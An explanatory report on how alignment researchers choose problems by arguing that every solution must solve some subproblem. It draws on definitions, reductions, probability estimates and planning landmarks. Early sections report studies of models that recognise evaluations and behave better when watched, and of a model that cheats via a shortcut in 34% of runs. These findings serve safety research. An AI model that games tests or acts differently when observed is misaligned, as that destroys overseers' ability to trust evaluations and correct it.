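# Necessary-Subproblem Arguments for Choosing Alignment Research Problems

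## The alignment problem and the argument for working on its necessary parts

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Nobody yet has a dependable method for systems much more capable than people, so researchers have to decide which part of the problem to study before they know what a solution will look like. Some use a necessary-subproblem argument, reasoning that every solution to alignment will have to solve a particular smaller problem X, and that X is therefore worth working on now.

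### What alignment means

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives a common working definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Christiano emphasizes "trying", so the definition concerns motives rather than knowledge or skill. A devoted human assistant can misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or buy apples when the employer prefers oranges, and still be aligned in this sense. Teaching the assistant more about the employer's tastes would improve the assistant's work without increasing alignment.

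Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system, and the system's motives cannot be inferred directly from the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. "What the operator wants" is even harder to define, and Christiano counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

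Others define alignment more broadly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. The project's definition requires systems to operate according to our goals "without unintended or harmful behaviours", which covers honest mistakes as well as bad motives. In this report, "the full problem" means building very capable AI systems that do what people intend. How broadly a researcher defines this problem affects which subproblems count as parts of it.

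### Why researchers cannot simply test their solutions

In most engineering, people who don't know the right design can build several candidates, test them and keep whatever works. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) why this approach fails for the systems that alignment researchers worry about most. He considers situations in which an AI has a real option to escape human control, and people's safety depends on the AI rejecting it. The only direct way to find out whether the AI would do so is to give it the option. If it takes the option and succeeds, nobody can correct the design and repeat the test. Developers therefore have to train and test the AI in safe situations and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to the dangerous ones, a challenge Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

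On its own this might be manageable. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance, and engineers did land people on the Moon without a string of failed landings first. With advanced AI, several things make it harder:

- Testers may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad even in safe situations, for instance when an AI takes a long series of complicated actions or might be lying.
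- They may recognise bad behaviour and not know how to train it away.
- Some conditions are impossible to stage, such as a world in which somebody has already invented nanotechnology.
- The AI may be working against the tests.
- Its internal workings are mostly opaque.

There are also fewer safe ways to test a more capable system, since one that is good enough at manipulation may be dangerous even to talk to at length.

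Weaker versions of the difficulty already occur. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a strategy paper from a team that studies the insides of neural networks, reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed that recognition by subtracting an associated pattern from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

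A single added sentence produced the effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). These results come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

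Tests don't always make a model look better than it is in real use, so marking every result down would not correct them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long agent tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's objective changed its performance substantially, and the right objective and a wrong one had opposite effects.

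Anthropic reported internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company said little about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior.

People can find and correct these errors, and Hsu and Arnesen could measure theirs because OpenAI had records of real use to compare with the tests. No such record can exist for a system taking control until the system has had a real chance to do so.

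### Choosing a problem when nobody knows the design

So researchers must do much of the work in advance, without an agreed method. The alignment team at UK AISI states that no known technical safeguard is reliable past AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). *The shortest path between Scylla and Charybdis*, a LessWrong post, treats the choice of a research direction as a problem in its own right, and notes that researchers can find the same work "too abstract" or "too concrete" depending on how they expect AI to become dangerous.

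In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) compares working on alignment to trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. A high-school student who wants to become a doctor can follow a list of steps (college, medical school, residency) because thousands of people have done it before. In 1940 nobody had built an amplifier out of solid material. By his account, the theories of the day did not work, the first concrete attempts failed, and it was not obvious which assumption was wrong. Anyone who had relied entirely on one detailed plan would probably have failed.

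Choosing the wrong problem can waste a lot of effort even when the work itself goes well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into components that people can understand. The team improved the standard scores for how accurately the components reproduce the original activity and how few components they use, but then couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. The technique was good for discovering unexpected things inside a model but disappointing for several other jobs the team had hoped it would do, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

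### The argument in its plainest form

The necessary-subproblem argument is meant to help researchers choose problems well under these conditions. The argument is that we need a solution to the full problem, and any such solution must solve X, so we should work on X.

A family in Japan that has decided to move abroad but hasn't chosen a country should apply for passports now, because it will need them wherever it goes. By the same reasoning, alignment researchers should find out how to connect the things people care about with the concepts an AI uses to represent the world, because an AI of any design must somehow make that connection.

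"Must" here means "is necessary". A condition is necessary for a goal if nobody can reach the goal without it, and sufficient if meeting it guarantees the goal. The family's passports are necessary for the move but far from sufficient. Passports, visas for Portugal, tickets to Lisbon and a flat there might together be sufficient, but the tickets to Lisbon are not necessary, because the family could move to Chile instead.

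The tickets matter because much planning in alignment starts from a sufficient set of parts. Carlsmith divides the control of an AI's motives into four steps. The AI should follow instructions in safe situations; it should not fake good behaviour in a way that spoils the evidence; it should keep following instructions in dangerous situations; and the instructions should rule out going rogue. This is a decomposition, a division of the full problem into parts that together would be enough to solve it, but a solution need not contain every part. For example, a system that acted well without taking instructions from anybody would not need the fourth step.

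The same goes for the method at UK AISI, where the alignment team takes a promising agenda, sketches the case that a system built that way would be safe, and turns the gaps in the case into well-defined subproblems. The agenda requires solving these subproblems, but that doesn't show that alignment itself does. The necessary-subproblem argument depends on this stronger claim.

### Why the argument appeals

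If X is part of every solution, then work on X stays useful however people build AI. A researcher doesn't have to guess which company will build it first, what kind of model it will use, or which safety method will succeed. When one approach fails, the work on X carries over to the next.

In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, Wentworth advises looking for "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that block progress on many different plans, and treating the plans themselves as predictions. For a semiconductor researcher in 1940, that would have meant building prototypes quickly, finding ways to see the electric fields and charges inside a material, and investigating every odd result until they could reproduce it. This work might have revealed that impure silicon was one of the things holding the field back.

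Wentworth chose abstraction as the bottleneck to work on in alignment. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth (2023) asks, roughly, which structures in an environment many different learning systems will come to use as internal concepts, and how anyone can detect them. In late 2021, Wentworth planned to aim AI systems at human values. By October 2022, corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it, looked like the better target. Although this is a large change in what one is trying to build, Wentworth reports that it altered the research priorities only at the margins.

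A single change of target, judged by the person who made it, is a weak test. Wentworth adds that two other researchers, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived at related questions from different agendas within about a year, as one would expect if the bottleneck is real. This is some evidence that it is, though people who follow the same debates can converge for other reasons. Calling something a robust bottleneck is also a weaker claim than calling it a necessary subproblem, since a robust bottleneck has to block many plans but not all of them.

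### Other ways to choose

Most researchers do not choose problems only this way. The most common alternative is probably to choose tractable problems, the ones they can make progress on. *Focus on the hardest part first*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the standard warning against this. Suppose that a research agenda needs solutions to A, B and C, and C looks very hard. If C proves impossible, the time spent on A is wasted, and A is especially tempting when it gives a constant feeling of progress. The post makes an exception when work on A would help with C or show whether C is feasible.

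Researchers who choose problems by neglectedness favor those that few others are working on, because they expect one more person to add more there than on a crowded problem. Funders also use this criterion. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* deliberately concentrates on areas that its compilers think the AI safety community underrates.

Google DeepMind's strategy paper gives the best-developed defence of fast experimental feedback. The team's year of work on sparse autoencoders is a large part of why it favours this approach. The team now starts from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested. It then looks for a "proxy task", which measures progress toward that goal on today's models. In one such task, researchers train a hidden aim into a model, and a second group, who do not know the aim, try to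 extract it. The team acknowledges that a method could succeed on the proxy and still miss the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly but fail against a strategic liar.

The same paper recommends choosing problems by comparative advantage, which means taking those that one's own skills suit better than other people's. For this team, that means work that involves manipulating a model's internals, whether or not it would be called interpretability. A reader replying to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects that reasoning about impact and comparative advantage steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind the most important breakthroughs, and invites others to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict what their theories would change. The objection also applies to the necessary-subproblem argument, under which researchers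 must likewise justify a problem by what it will be needed for.

Researchers often combine these considerations with necessity. Necessity conflicts most sharply with the need for feedback, because a problem that matters because it will arise in every future system may have no good proxy in present ones. Where the available proxies are very poor, Google DeepMind usually advises waiting for more capable models, but someone persuaded that the problem is necessary will be tempted to start anyway.

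Whether that is wise depends on three questions that the argument as stated leaves open. The step from "any solution must solve X" to "work on X" needs other premises, so when is it justified? What if X is solved as a by-product of other work, much as an employer who arranges the family's whole move might also handle the passports? And how have the research agendas that relied on the argument fared?

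## From "any solution must solve X" to "work on X": the missing premises

The necessary-subproblem argument rests on the claim that every solution to the full problem contains or yields a solution to X. If this claim is true, a researcher can draw definite conclusions about how hard X is and which plans can succeed, but cannot yet conclude that anyone should work on X.

### What follows from necessity alone

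Computer scientists have a precise version of the necessity claim. They say that problem A reduces to problem B when anyone with a method for solving B could use it, with a modest amount of extra work, to solve A. Take a calculator that can add, subtract, halve and square numbers but has no multiplication key. Its owner can still multiply, because

ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2

You can calculate 7 × 5 by squaring their sum, 12, and then 7 and 5, to get 144, 49 and 25, subtracting the last two from the first to get 70, and halving the result. So multiplication reduces to squaring. The direction is easy to get backwards. If every solution to alignment yields a solution to X, then X reduces to alignment, not alignment to X.

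X counts as a necessary subproblem only if a solution to the full problem already contains an answer to X, or if someone could extract one with little extra work. Without that limit on extra work, the idea becomes empty. Someone could "reduce" a very hard logic puzzle to the question of whether a number is zero by searching for years for the answer, then writing 0 for yes and 1 for no. All the difficulty would be in the translation. Similarly, people with a superhumanly capable AI that did what they intended could ask it to solve almost any open problem in medicine or mathematics. In a loose sense, alignment would "yield" a malaria vaccine, but that is no reason for alignment researchers to study malaria.

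With that condition in place, necessity puts a ceiling on how hard X can be:

difficulty of X ≤ difficulty of the full problem + cost of extracting X from a solution to it

This isn't much information. X may be nearly as hard as the whole of alignment, or it may be trivial, like getting electricity, which every plan for building safe AI needs. The same inequality sets a minimum difficulty for the full problem, which can be easier than X by at most the effort of extraction. It doesn't show how much work would remain after X was solved.

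If no method can solve X, and any solution to the full problem would yield one, then the full problem has no solution either. The standard proof of Rice's theorem works this way. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Rice's theorem extends that result to almost any question about what programs do, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the proof. Suppose that some programs' behaviour has a certain property and others' lacks it, and that a checker could tell which, for every program. Let Q be a program that has the property, and assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks it. (If not, the proof works with the roles swapped.) To find out whether a machine M halts on some input, we could write a new program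 that first runs M on that input and then, if M halts, does whatever Q does. The new program has the property exactly when M halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses results of this kind to argue that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. One result is that deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard for simple neural networks, meaning no known method is efficient in every case, and undecidable for systems that can run arbitrary programs. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

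Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but developers choose which system to build, and they need only one they can vouch for. Solving alignment therefore doesn't require a universal checker, and the theorem doesn't make alignment impossible. Anyone who argues that alignment is impossible because X is impossible has to show that alignment requires the version of X that the theorem rules out.

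Necessity also bears on plans. A plan that cannot handle X will fail, because a successful plan would have yielded a solution to X.

### Why "work on X" does not yet follow

People can agree that a subproblem is necessary and still disagree about whether to work on it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, included an example in a 2022 review of alignment plans. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had argued that alignment requires "value extrapolation", which means extending what a system has learned about which situations are desirable to situations unlike its training examples. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the review, agreed that people would need to do this eventually but thought it was the wrong place to put effort. He thought the field's big bottleneck was understanding what goes on inside AI systems. He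 also expected little overlap between making a present-day image classifier more cautious and making AGI safe, and compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator.

Philosophers have studied the same step in everyday reasoning, from "you ought to reach this goal" to "you ought to take this necessary means". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes cases that challenge it. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth knows that this must cause pain. The dentist has to intend to use the instruments, but need not intend to cause the pain, because it will come anyway. A new doctoral student will eventually have to submit some final paperwork, but need not form the intention now if she can trust herself to do so when the time comes. Professor Procrastinate has been invited to review a book. He can write the review only if he accepts,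 but he is very unlikely to write it even then, so it is doubtful that he should accept.

The pain, the paperwork and the acceptance are all truly necessary. What each case lacks is some further fact that would make it worth acting on the necessity now. For a research problem, there are four such facts to establish:

- Nobody will solve X anyway by the time the full solution needs it.
- A solution that researchers find separately will fit the eventual whole.
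- Effort now makes a solution to X more likely.
- People can solve the rest of the full problem too.

The dentist's pain corresponds to an incidental solution, a by-product of other work. AI systems that do alignment research might also remove the need for anyone to work on X. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set groups of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on one alignment failure at a time, such as deception, sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, saw the scores on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

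For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and picking the best of roughly 150 scored methods inflates the agents' result. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. If X is a failure that good benchmarks already measure, a person who works on it by hand may well add little.

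For other subproblems, nobody knows how to score the results. Chen and colleagues themselves contrast their ten failures with harder-to-supervise work such as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI systems may do such research badly even if they aren't trying to sabotage it. It focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a good result on today's proxies implies about a future system. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that share assumptions and so may all be wrong together. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, so people may discover such a mistake only after deploying a misaligned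 AI.

If Bowkis and colleagues are right, a necessary subproblem of this kind is much less likely to be solved without deliberate effort. People may also think X is solved when it isn't, so the question is whether someone will actually solve it. The doctoral student can safely put off her paperwork because nothing will stop her from doing it later, but alignment researchers can't be sure they will be able to solve X later, and some conceptual work may take years no matter how many people join in at the end.

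Every finished solution to alignment would include some answer to X, but an answer found earlier by studying X alone may not fit into that solution. Similarly, a family needs passports to move abroad, but passports it gets now may expire before it moves. Bensinger's point about bridges and elevators was an objection of this kind.

*You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986) offers a test of whether effort on X would make a difference. Richard Hamming recalled that nobody at Bell Labs, where he had worked, studied time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He didn't consider these problems important, because nobody had a "reasonable attack" on them. By that standard, a subproblem could be necessary for alignment but not currently important. Hamming still thought scientists should remember problems they can't yet attack. He observed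 that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 problems in mind for which they are looking for an attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. If X is necessary for alignment, that is a good reason to include it among those problems.

Professor Procrastinate can accept the invitation, but his difficulty is with writing the review. Similarly, if no one is going to solve the other parts of alignment, a solution to X does not help with alignment. Some philosophers reply that he ought to accept anyway. He ought to write the review, which requires accepting, so if he also ought to decline, he has two obligations that he cannot both meet. This reply has some force for a professor who controls both steps, but less for an alignment researcher, because most of the remaining work depends on other people and the researcher can only estimate what they will do.

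### Putting a value on work on X

Each of these premises can hold to a greater or lesser degree, so it is natural to combine them as probabilities. The value of a piece of work on X, measured by how much it adds to the probability of solving the full problem, is

P(X needed) × P(not solved otherwise) × P(solution fits) × gain in P(X solved) × P(rest solved)

Each factor is conditional on those before it. "Not solved otherwise" means that without this work, X would still be open when the full solution needed it. The gain is therefore the chance that the work solves X in that situation.

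These conditions change the estimates. If X would stay open despite other people's efforts, it is probably hard, so the estimated gain should be lower than a first impression of X suggests. If someone then solves it, the field is probably more capable than it seemed, which makes the rest of the problem look more tractable.

Suppose a researcher is choosing between a subproblem that almost any solution will have to solve and one that only some approaches will have to solve. The numbers in this example are invented.

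| Factor | Nearly certain necessity | Optional subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| P(X needed) | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| P(not solved otherwise) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| P(solution fits) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Gain in P(X solved) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(rest solved) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value of the work | 0.0019 | 0.0045 |

The optional subproblem is worth more than twice as much, even though the eventual solution probably won't need it, mainly because the necessary one has an 80% chance of being solved without this work. Complete certainty that it was necessary would raise its value only to 0.0020. The two would be equally valuable if the necessary subproblem's chance of staying unsolved without this work were about 0.47 instead of 0.2.

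A proof of necessity also has a limited effect on the value. If the optional subproblem were shown to be necessary and the other factors stayed fixed, the first factor would rise from 0.4 to 1, multiplying the value by 2.5. That is less than the fourfold difference between the two columns in the chance that a subproblem stays open.

Multiplying a string of guessed probabilities can easily produce a bad estimate. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that Trump had to get through six stages with a 50% chance at each. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

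Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. He says people fail to assume at each stage that all the earlier ones went well, and they often overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky criticized, among others, Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, was to work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because one was far likelier than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

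A researcher choosing between subproblems needs to know which product is larger more than the exact size of either, so a habit that lowers both estimates by the same proportion will not affect the choice. Overlooked routes are a greater concern because they can favour one subproblem over the other. For example, solving an optional subproblem X may rescue an approach that people would otherwise have abandoned, which makes it more likely that X is needed. Multiplying by a fixed 0.4 does not account for this effect.

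The product also has no term for costs or side effects. Soares supports research on the inner workings of AI systems, but a "grim part" of him expects people to use it to make AI more capable long before the research is good enough for the hardest alignment problems.

### Rejecting plans and choosing what to work on

A researcher who only wants to rule out bad plans can ignore most of these factors. Logan Riggs's *Alignment as Constraints* (2022) starts from the space of all possible research directions, which includes putting resources into McDonald's HR department. It then narrows this space by adding constraints that every alignment proposal should meet.

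The same method works on a single family of proposals, such as those for a boxed AI, which can affect the world only through a few channels that its builders have chosen. Anyone who proposes one must explain how to keep the AI confined to those channels, and how an AI so limited could still perform a "pivotal act", something big enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI. Riggs expects most boxing proposals to fail, and is more excited about any that deals competently with both difficulties.

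If every solution must deal with X and a plan can't, then the plan is not a complete solution. This criticism doesn't depend on whether somebody else will solve X, whether anyone has a good approach to it, or whether the rest of alignment is feasible. But the critic does have to show that the plan can't deal with X, since a plan that never mentions X may still solve it along the way.

Riggs acknowledges that constraints mostly show people what not to work on. To find new directions, the essay separately suggests breaking existing proposals into interesting components and recombining them, while accepting that most combinations will be trash.

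Soares's review uses necessity both to judge plans and to say where effort should go. It focuses on the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities begin to generalise rapidly to new domains but its alignment fails to keep up. Soares calls solving this problem "necessary but not sufficient" and asks whether each of about a dozen plans would address it. Soares rates training AIs to be truthful poorly because it doesn't explain how to keep a system aimed at truth, or at anything else, once the turn comes. Wentworth's research on abstraction fares better because Soares thinks it would solve a large part of the problem if it succeeded, though he doubts that it will. Soares discusses most of the plans through dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warns that these may misrepresent the real ones.

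Soares needs only the necessity claim and a fair reading of each plan to judge the plans. The review's larger complaint, that too few people are attacking the problem, also relies on the claims that very little effort is going into it and that it is "normally hard" rather than extraordinarily hard. Someone could accept all the verdicts on the plans and still doubt either of these claims.

Soares's estimates leave the value of joining this research quite uncertain. At the previous decade's rate of progress, he would expect some of the theoretical work he favours to take a century to explain minds well enough to align them. Early breakthroughs might shorten that, and having fifty people work on it instead of three to six might too. A single researcher will find it hard to estimate the gain from joining because it depends so much on how many others join.

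Soares still sees some value in plans that fail the test. He is glad that some people are trying to avoid the problem, and objects mainly that the field has contingency plans but almost nobody working on "Plan A". One way to avoid it is Eric Drexler's proposal to rely on many narrow AI services, none of which pursues its own goals for the future. Soares expects this to fail. But if it worked, people could get the benefits of advanced AI without solving the sharp left turn, and anyone who had rejected plans for not addressing that problem would have rejected a good one.

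## What it means to say that any solution must solve X

The claim that any solution to alignment "must" solve X can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. The family moving abroad from Japan can illustrate all four.

| Why the family "must" do it | Example | How to test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The goal includes it by definition | Leave Japan | Try to describe a success without it, and see whether the description contradicts itself |
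| A proof shows it, given some assumptions | Get passports, assuming that every border guard demands one | Check the proof, then check whether the assumptions are true |
| Every plan so far includes it | Translate the birth certificates, because all three countries the family has looked into ask for this | Look for a plan that leaves it out |
| The family would need it if things went badly | Save six months' living costs, in case neither parent finds work | Look for a plausible case in which the family succeeds without it |

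Only a definition or a proof can support the full claim that every solution must solve X. If X has merely appeared in every plan so far, a later plan may not need it. If people need X only when things go badly, some solutions succeed without it, and working on X is a kind of insurance.

### Necessary by definition

No new method can overturn a claim that is true by definition, but the claim may stop being true if someone defines the goal differently. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates several goals that people tend to conflate.

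Carlsmith starts with two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control", in which AIs that act against the intentions of their designers and users become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means having access to the main benefits of superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task. To solve the alignment problem in Carlsmith's sense, people must achieve both goals while building superintelligent agents and becoming able to safely elicit those agents' main beneficial capabilities. Eliciting a capability means getting the performance the AI would give if it tried its best to do the task in the desired way.

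Instead of solving the problem, people could avoid it by never building superintelligent agents. They could also handle it by building such agents but using them only for a few tasks, such as research in mathematics, or only under very tight restrictions. Either way, they might still get the benefits from alternatives such as narrower AIs, agents only somewhat better than humans, or detailed emulations of human brains. So learning to elicit a superintelligent agent's main capabilities is necessary for solving the problem, but not for avoiding or handling it.

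Definitions of a solution differ on whether the AI must have good motives. Christiano's definition requires a solution to get the AI's motives right. Carlsmith deliberately leaves that requirement out and requires only that people can safely get the performance they want. In principle, a superintelligence with values rather different from ours could meet Carlsmith's standard if its circumstances gave it no good opportunity to misbehave.

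Carlsmith also lists five stricter standards that people sometimes have in mind, each of which makes something further necessary.

| Standard | What it makes necessary |
|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | Being able to continue safely to the most capable agents that anyone could ever build |
| Fully competitive safety | Making safety so cheap that careful developers can keep up with extremely incautious ones |
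| Permanent safety | Preventing loss of control forever |
| Near-term safety | Preventing it for roughly the first few decades after superintelligence |
| Complete alignment | Giving AIs the values that people would endorse in the limit of reflection |

He leaves all of these out of his definition, largely because people who had solved the problem in his weaker sense could get safe, superintelligent help with whatever remained. That hope adds an item to his own list, because it requires some superintelligent AIs to actually choose to help keep the next generation safe.

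Under the weaker definition, a developer could also solve the problem when another developer's rogue AI is already loose, and still lose control of the future. A researcher who wants near-term safety will therefore call coordination between developers a necessary subproblem, while Carlsmith can leave it out, even though they may agree on all the facts. It helps to have both sides write down what would count as success before they argue over whether X is necessary.

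### Proved under stated assumptions

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) treats alignment as reaching agreement and proves a lower bound on the communication this requires.

In the simplest version, a human called Alice and a robot called Rob share one task. The task can be in any of D states, and a function f assigns each state a number between 0 and 1, which might measure how good that state is. Alice and Rob each start with their own probabilities for the states (their "priors") and some private information about which state is real. They take turns sending messages, such as their current estimates of f, and each message lets the receiver rule out some states. They agree when their estimates differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. In the general version, N agents must agree on each of M tasks.

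Nayebi first gives a procedure that always works. For two agents and one task it takes on the order of

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages. D can be enormous, since a task described by 30 yes-or-no features already has about a billion states. The D term comes from the agents' different priors. Scott Aaronson had shown earlier that two agents with the same prior can reach agreement in a number of messages that does not depend on D.

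This is an upper bound. It shows that so many messages are enough, and leaves open whether some better procedure could manage with fewer. A claim of necessity needs a lower bound, and Nayebi's is that for some functions and priors, any procedure at all must exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. The proof uses a guessing game. Alice and Rob each hold a secret whole number, drawn evenly from a long range, and f is the sum of the two numbers, scaled down. Suppose that Rob sends t bits about its number. Rob then has only 2ᵗ different messages to choose from, and after any one of them, Alice's best estimate will be close enough for only a narrow band of Rob's possible numbers. The chance of agreement is therefore at most a constant times ε × 2ᵗ. To make agreement likely, t has to be at least about log₂(1/ε), so every halving of the permitted error costs one more bit. The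 numbers for different tasks are separate, so nothing that the agents learn on one task helps with the next, and the cost grows in proportion to M.

The N² factor is less secure. Nayebi adds up the minimum for every pair of agents, which assumes that bits sent for one pair cannot also serve another, but in this game they can. The first agent could send its number to the second, which adds its own and passes on the total, and so on until the last agent sends the final sum to everyone. That takes about 2N messages, each only slightly longer than those for a single pair, while the number of pairs is close to N²/2. Every agent still has to reveal something about its own number, so a lower bound proportional to M × N × log(1/ε) holds.

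Some of Nayebi's assumptions make the lower bound more convincing. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and exchange messages without noise, and real people and machines are unlikely to do better. Other assumptions limit what it can show about alignment:

- The hard cases are ones that Nayebi constructed. Real tasks overlap, and an AI that has learned on a thousand tasks what its user counts as damage need not settle the matter again on the next.
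- The game gives both agents the same prior, and D does not appear in the lower bound. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone has to pay the cost of a huge number of states.
- The agents want to agree. The model leaves out an AI that understands perfectly well what Alice wants and is trying to do something else, which is the central case of misalignment on Christiano's definition.

The proof supports a fairly modest conclusion. A method that aligns an AI by exchanging messages about its tasks cannot treat an exponential number of tasks as unrelated, so it has to make what the AI learns on one task carry over to others.

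### Necessary only in the worst case

Nayebi's lower bound applies to the hardest functions, and other functions may need far less communication. Informal claims about what alignment "must" include often hold only for the hardest cases too, though the people who make them don't always say so.

Complete alignment is a good example. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the classic case for it, a superintelligence pursues its long-term goals with extreme force. Neither outside restrictions nor inner rules such as "don't lie" will contain it, and it will not let people correct it or shut it down. Human values are also fragile, so pursuing even slightly wrong goals this hard leads to a future with almost nothing of value. If all of this is true, people have to get the AI's values exactly right. Carlsmith doesn't assume any of it, and if the inner rules hold, or people can still switch the AI off,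 a rougher match between its values and theirs may be good enough.

Such a case is easy to describe, so not every solution needs exactly right values. Research on them can still be reasonable, because nobody knows how bad the real case will be. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, accepts only methods for which it can find no plausible story of failure. But anyone estimating the value of such work should set P(X needed) to the probability of the bad case, not to 1.

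### Landmarks: an exact version

In automated planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. A landmark is very close to a necessary subproblem, but the planning program has the advantage of a complete description of what it can do.

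Suppose that a courier has to take a blood sample from a clinic to a hospital on the other side of a river, and the map shows three routes:

1. clinic → market → bridge → hospital
2. clinic → market → station → bridge → hospital
3. clinic → school → bridge → hospital

Being at the bridge is a landmark because all three routes cross it. The third route goes past the school instead of the market, so being at the market is not a landmark. But every route passes through at least one of the two, so "market or school" is what planning researchers call a disjunctive landmark, even though the courier can skip either place.

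Now somebody starts a ferry service that is not on the map, which adds a fourth route:

4. clinic → school → ferry → hospital

| Place | Routes that use it, before the ferry | Routes that use it, after the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 3 of 3 (landmark) | 3 of 4 |
| Market | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| School | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Market or school | 3 of 3 (landmark) | 4 of 4 (landmark) |
| Bridge or ferry | 3 of 3 (landmark) | 4 of 4 (landmark) |

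The bridge is no longer a landmark, although the bridge itself hasn't changed. Adding a route can remove landmarks but never create them, and closing a route does the opposite. If a flood cut off the school on the original map, only the first two routes would be left, and the market would become a landmark. Similarly, dismissing a family of alignment plans can make more subproblems look necessary, because fewer plans remain.

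On a small map, you can test whether a place is a landmark by erasing it and checking whether the courier can still reach the hospital. A planning program usually has no such map, only a list of facts and of actions that change them, and just 40 true-or-false facts allow more than a trillion situations. Keyder, Richter and Helmert note in *Sound and Complete Landmarks for And/Or Graphs* that verifying that a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case.

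Testing whether a fact is a landmark is at least as hard as testing whether a planning task can be solved, which is PSPACE-complete. Any planning task can be given a bypass that always leads to the goal but requires some new fact L along the way. If the original task has a solution, a plan can reach the goal without the bypass, so L is not a landmark. If it has no solution, every plan has to use the bypass, so L is a landmark. Testing whether L is a landmark therefore also determines whether the original task can be solved. Showing that something is necessary means showing that no plan works without it.

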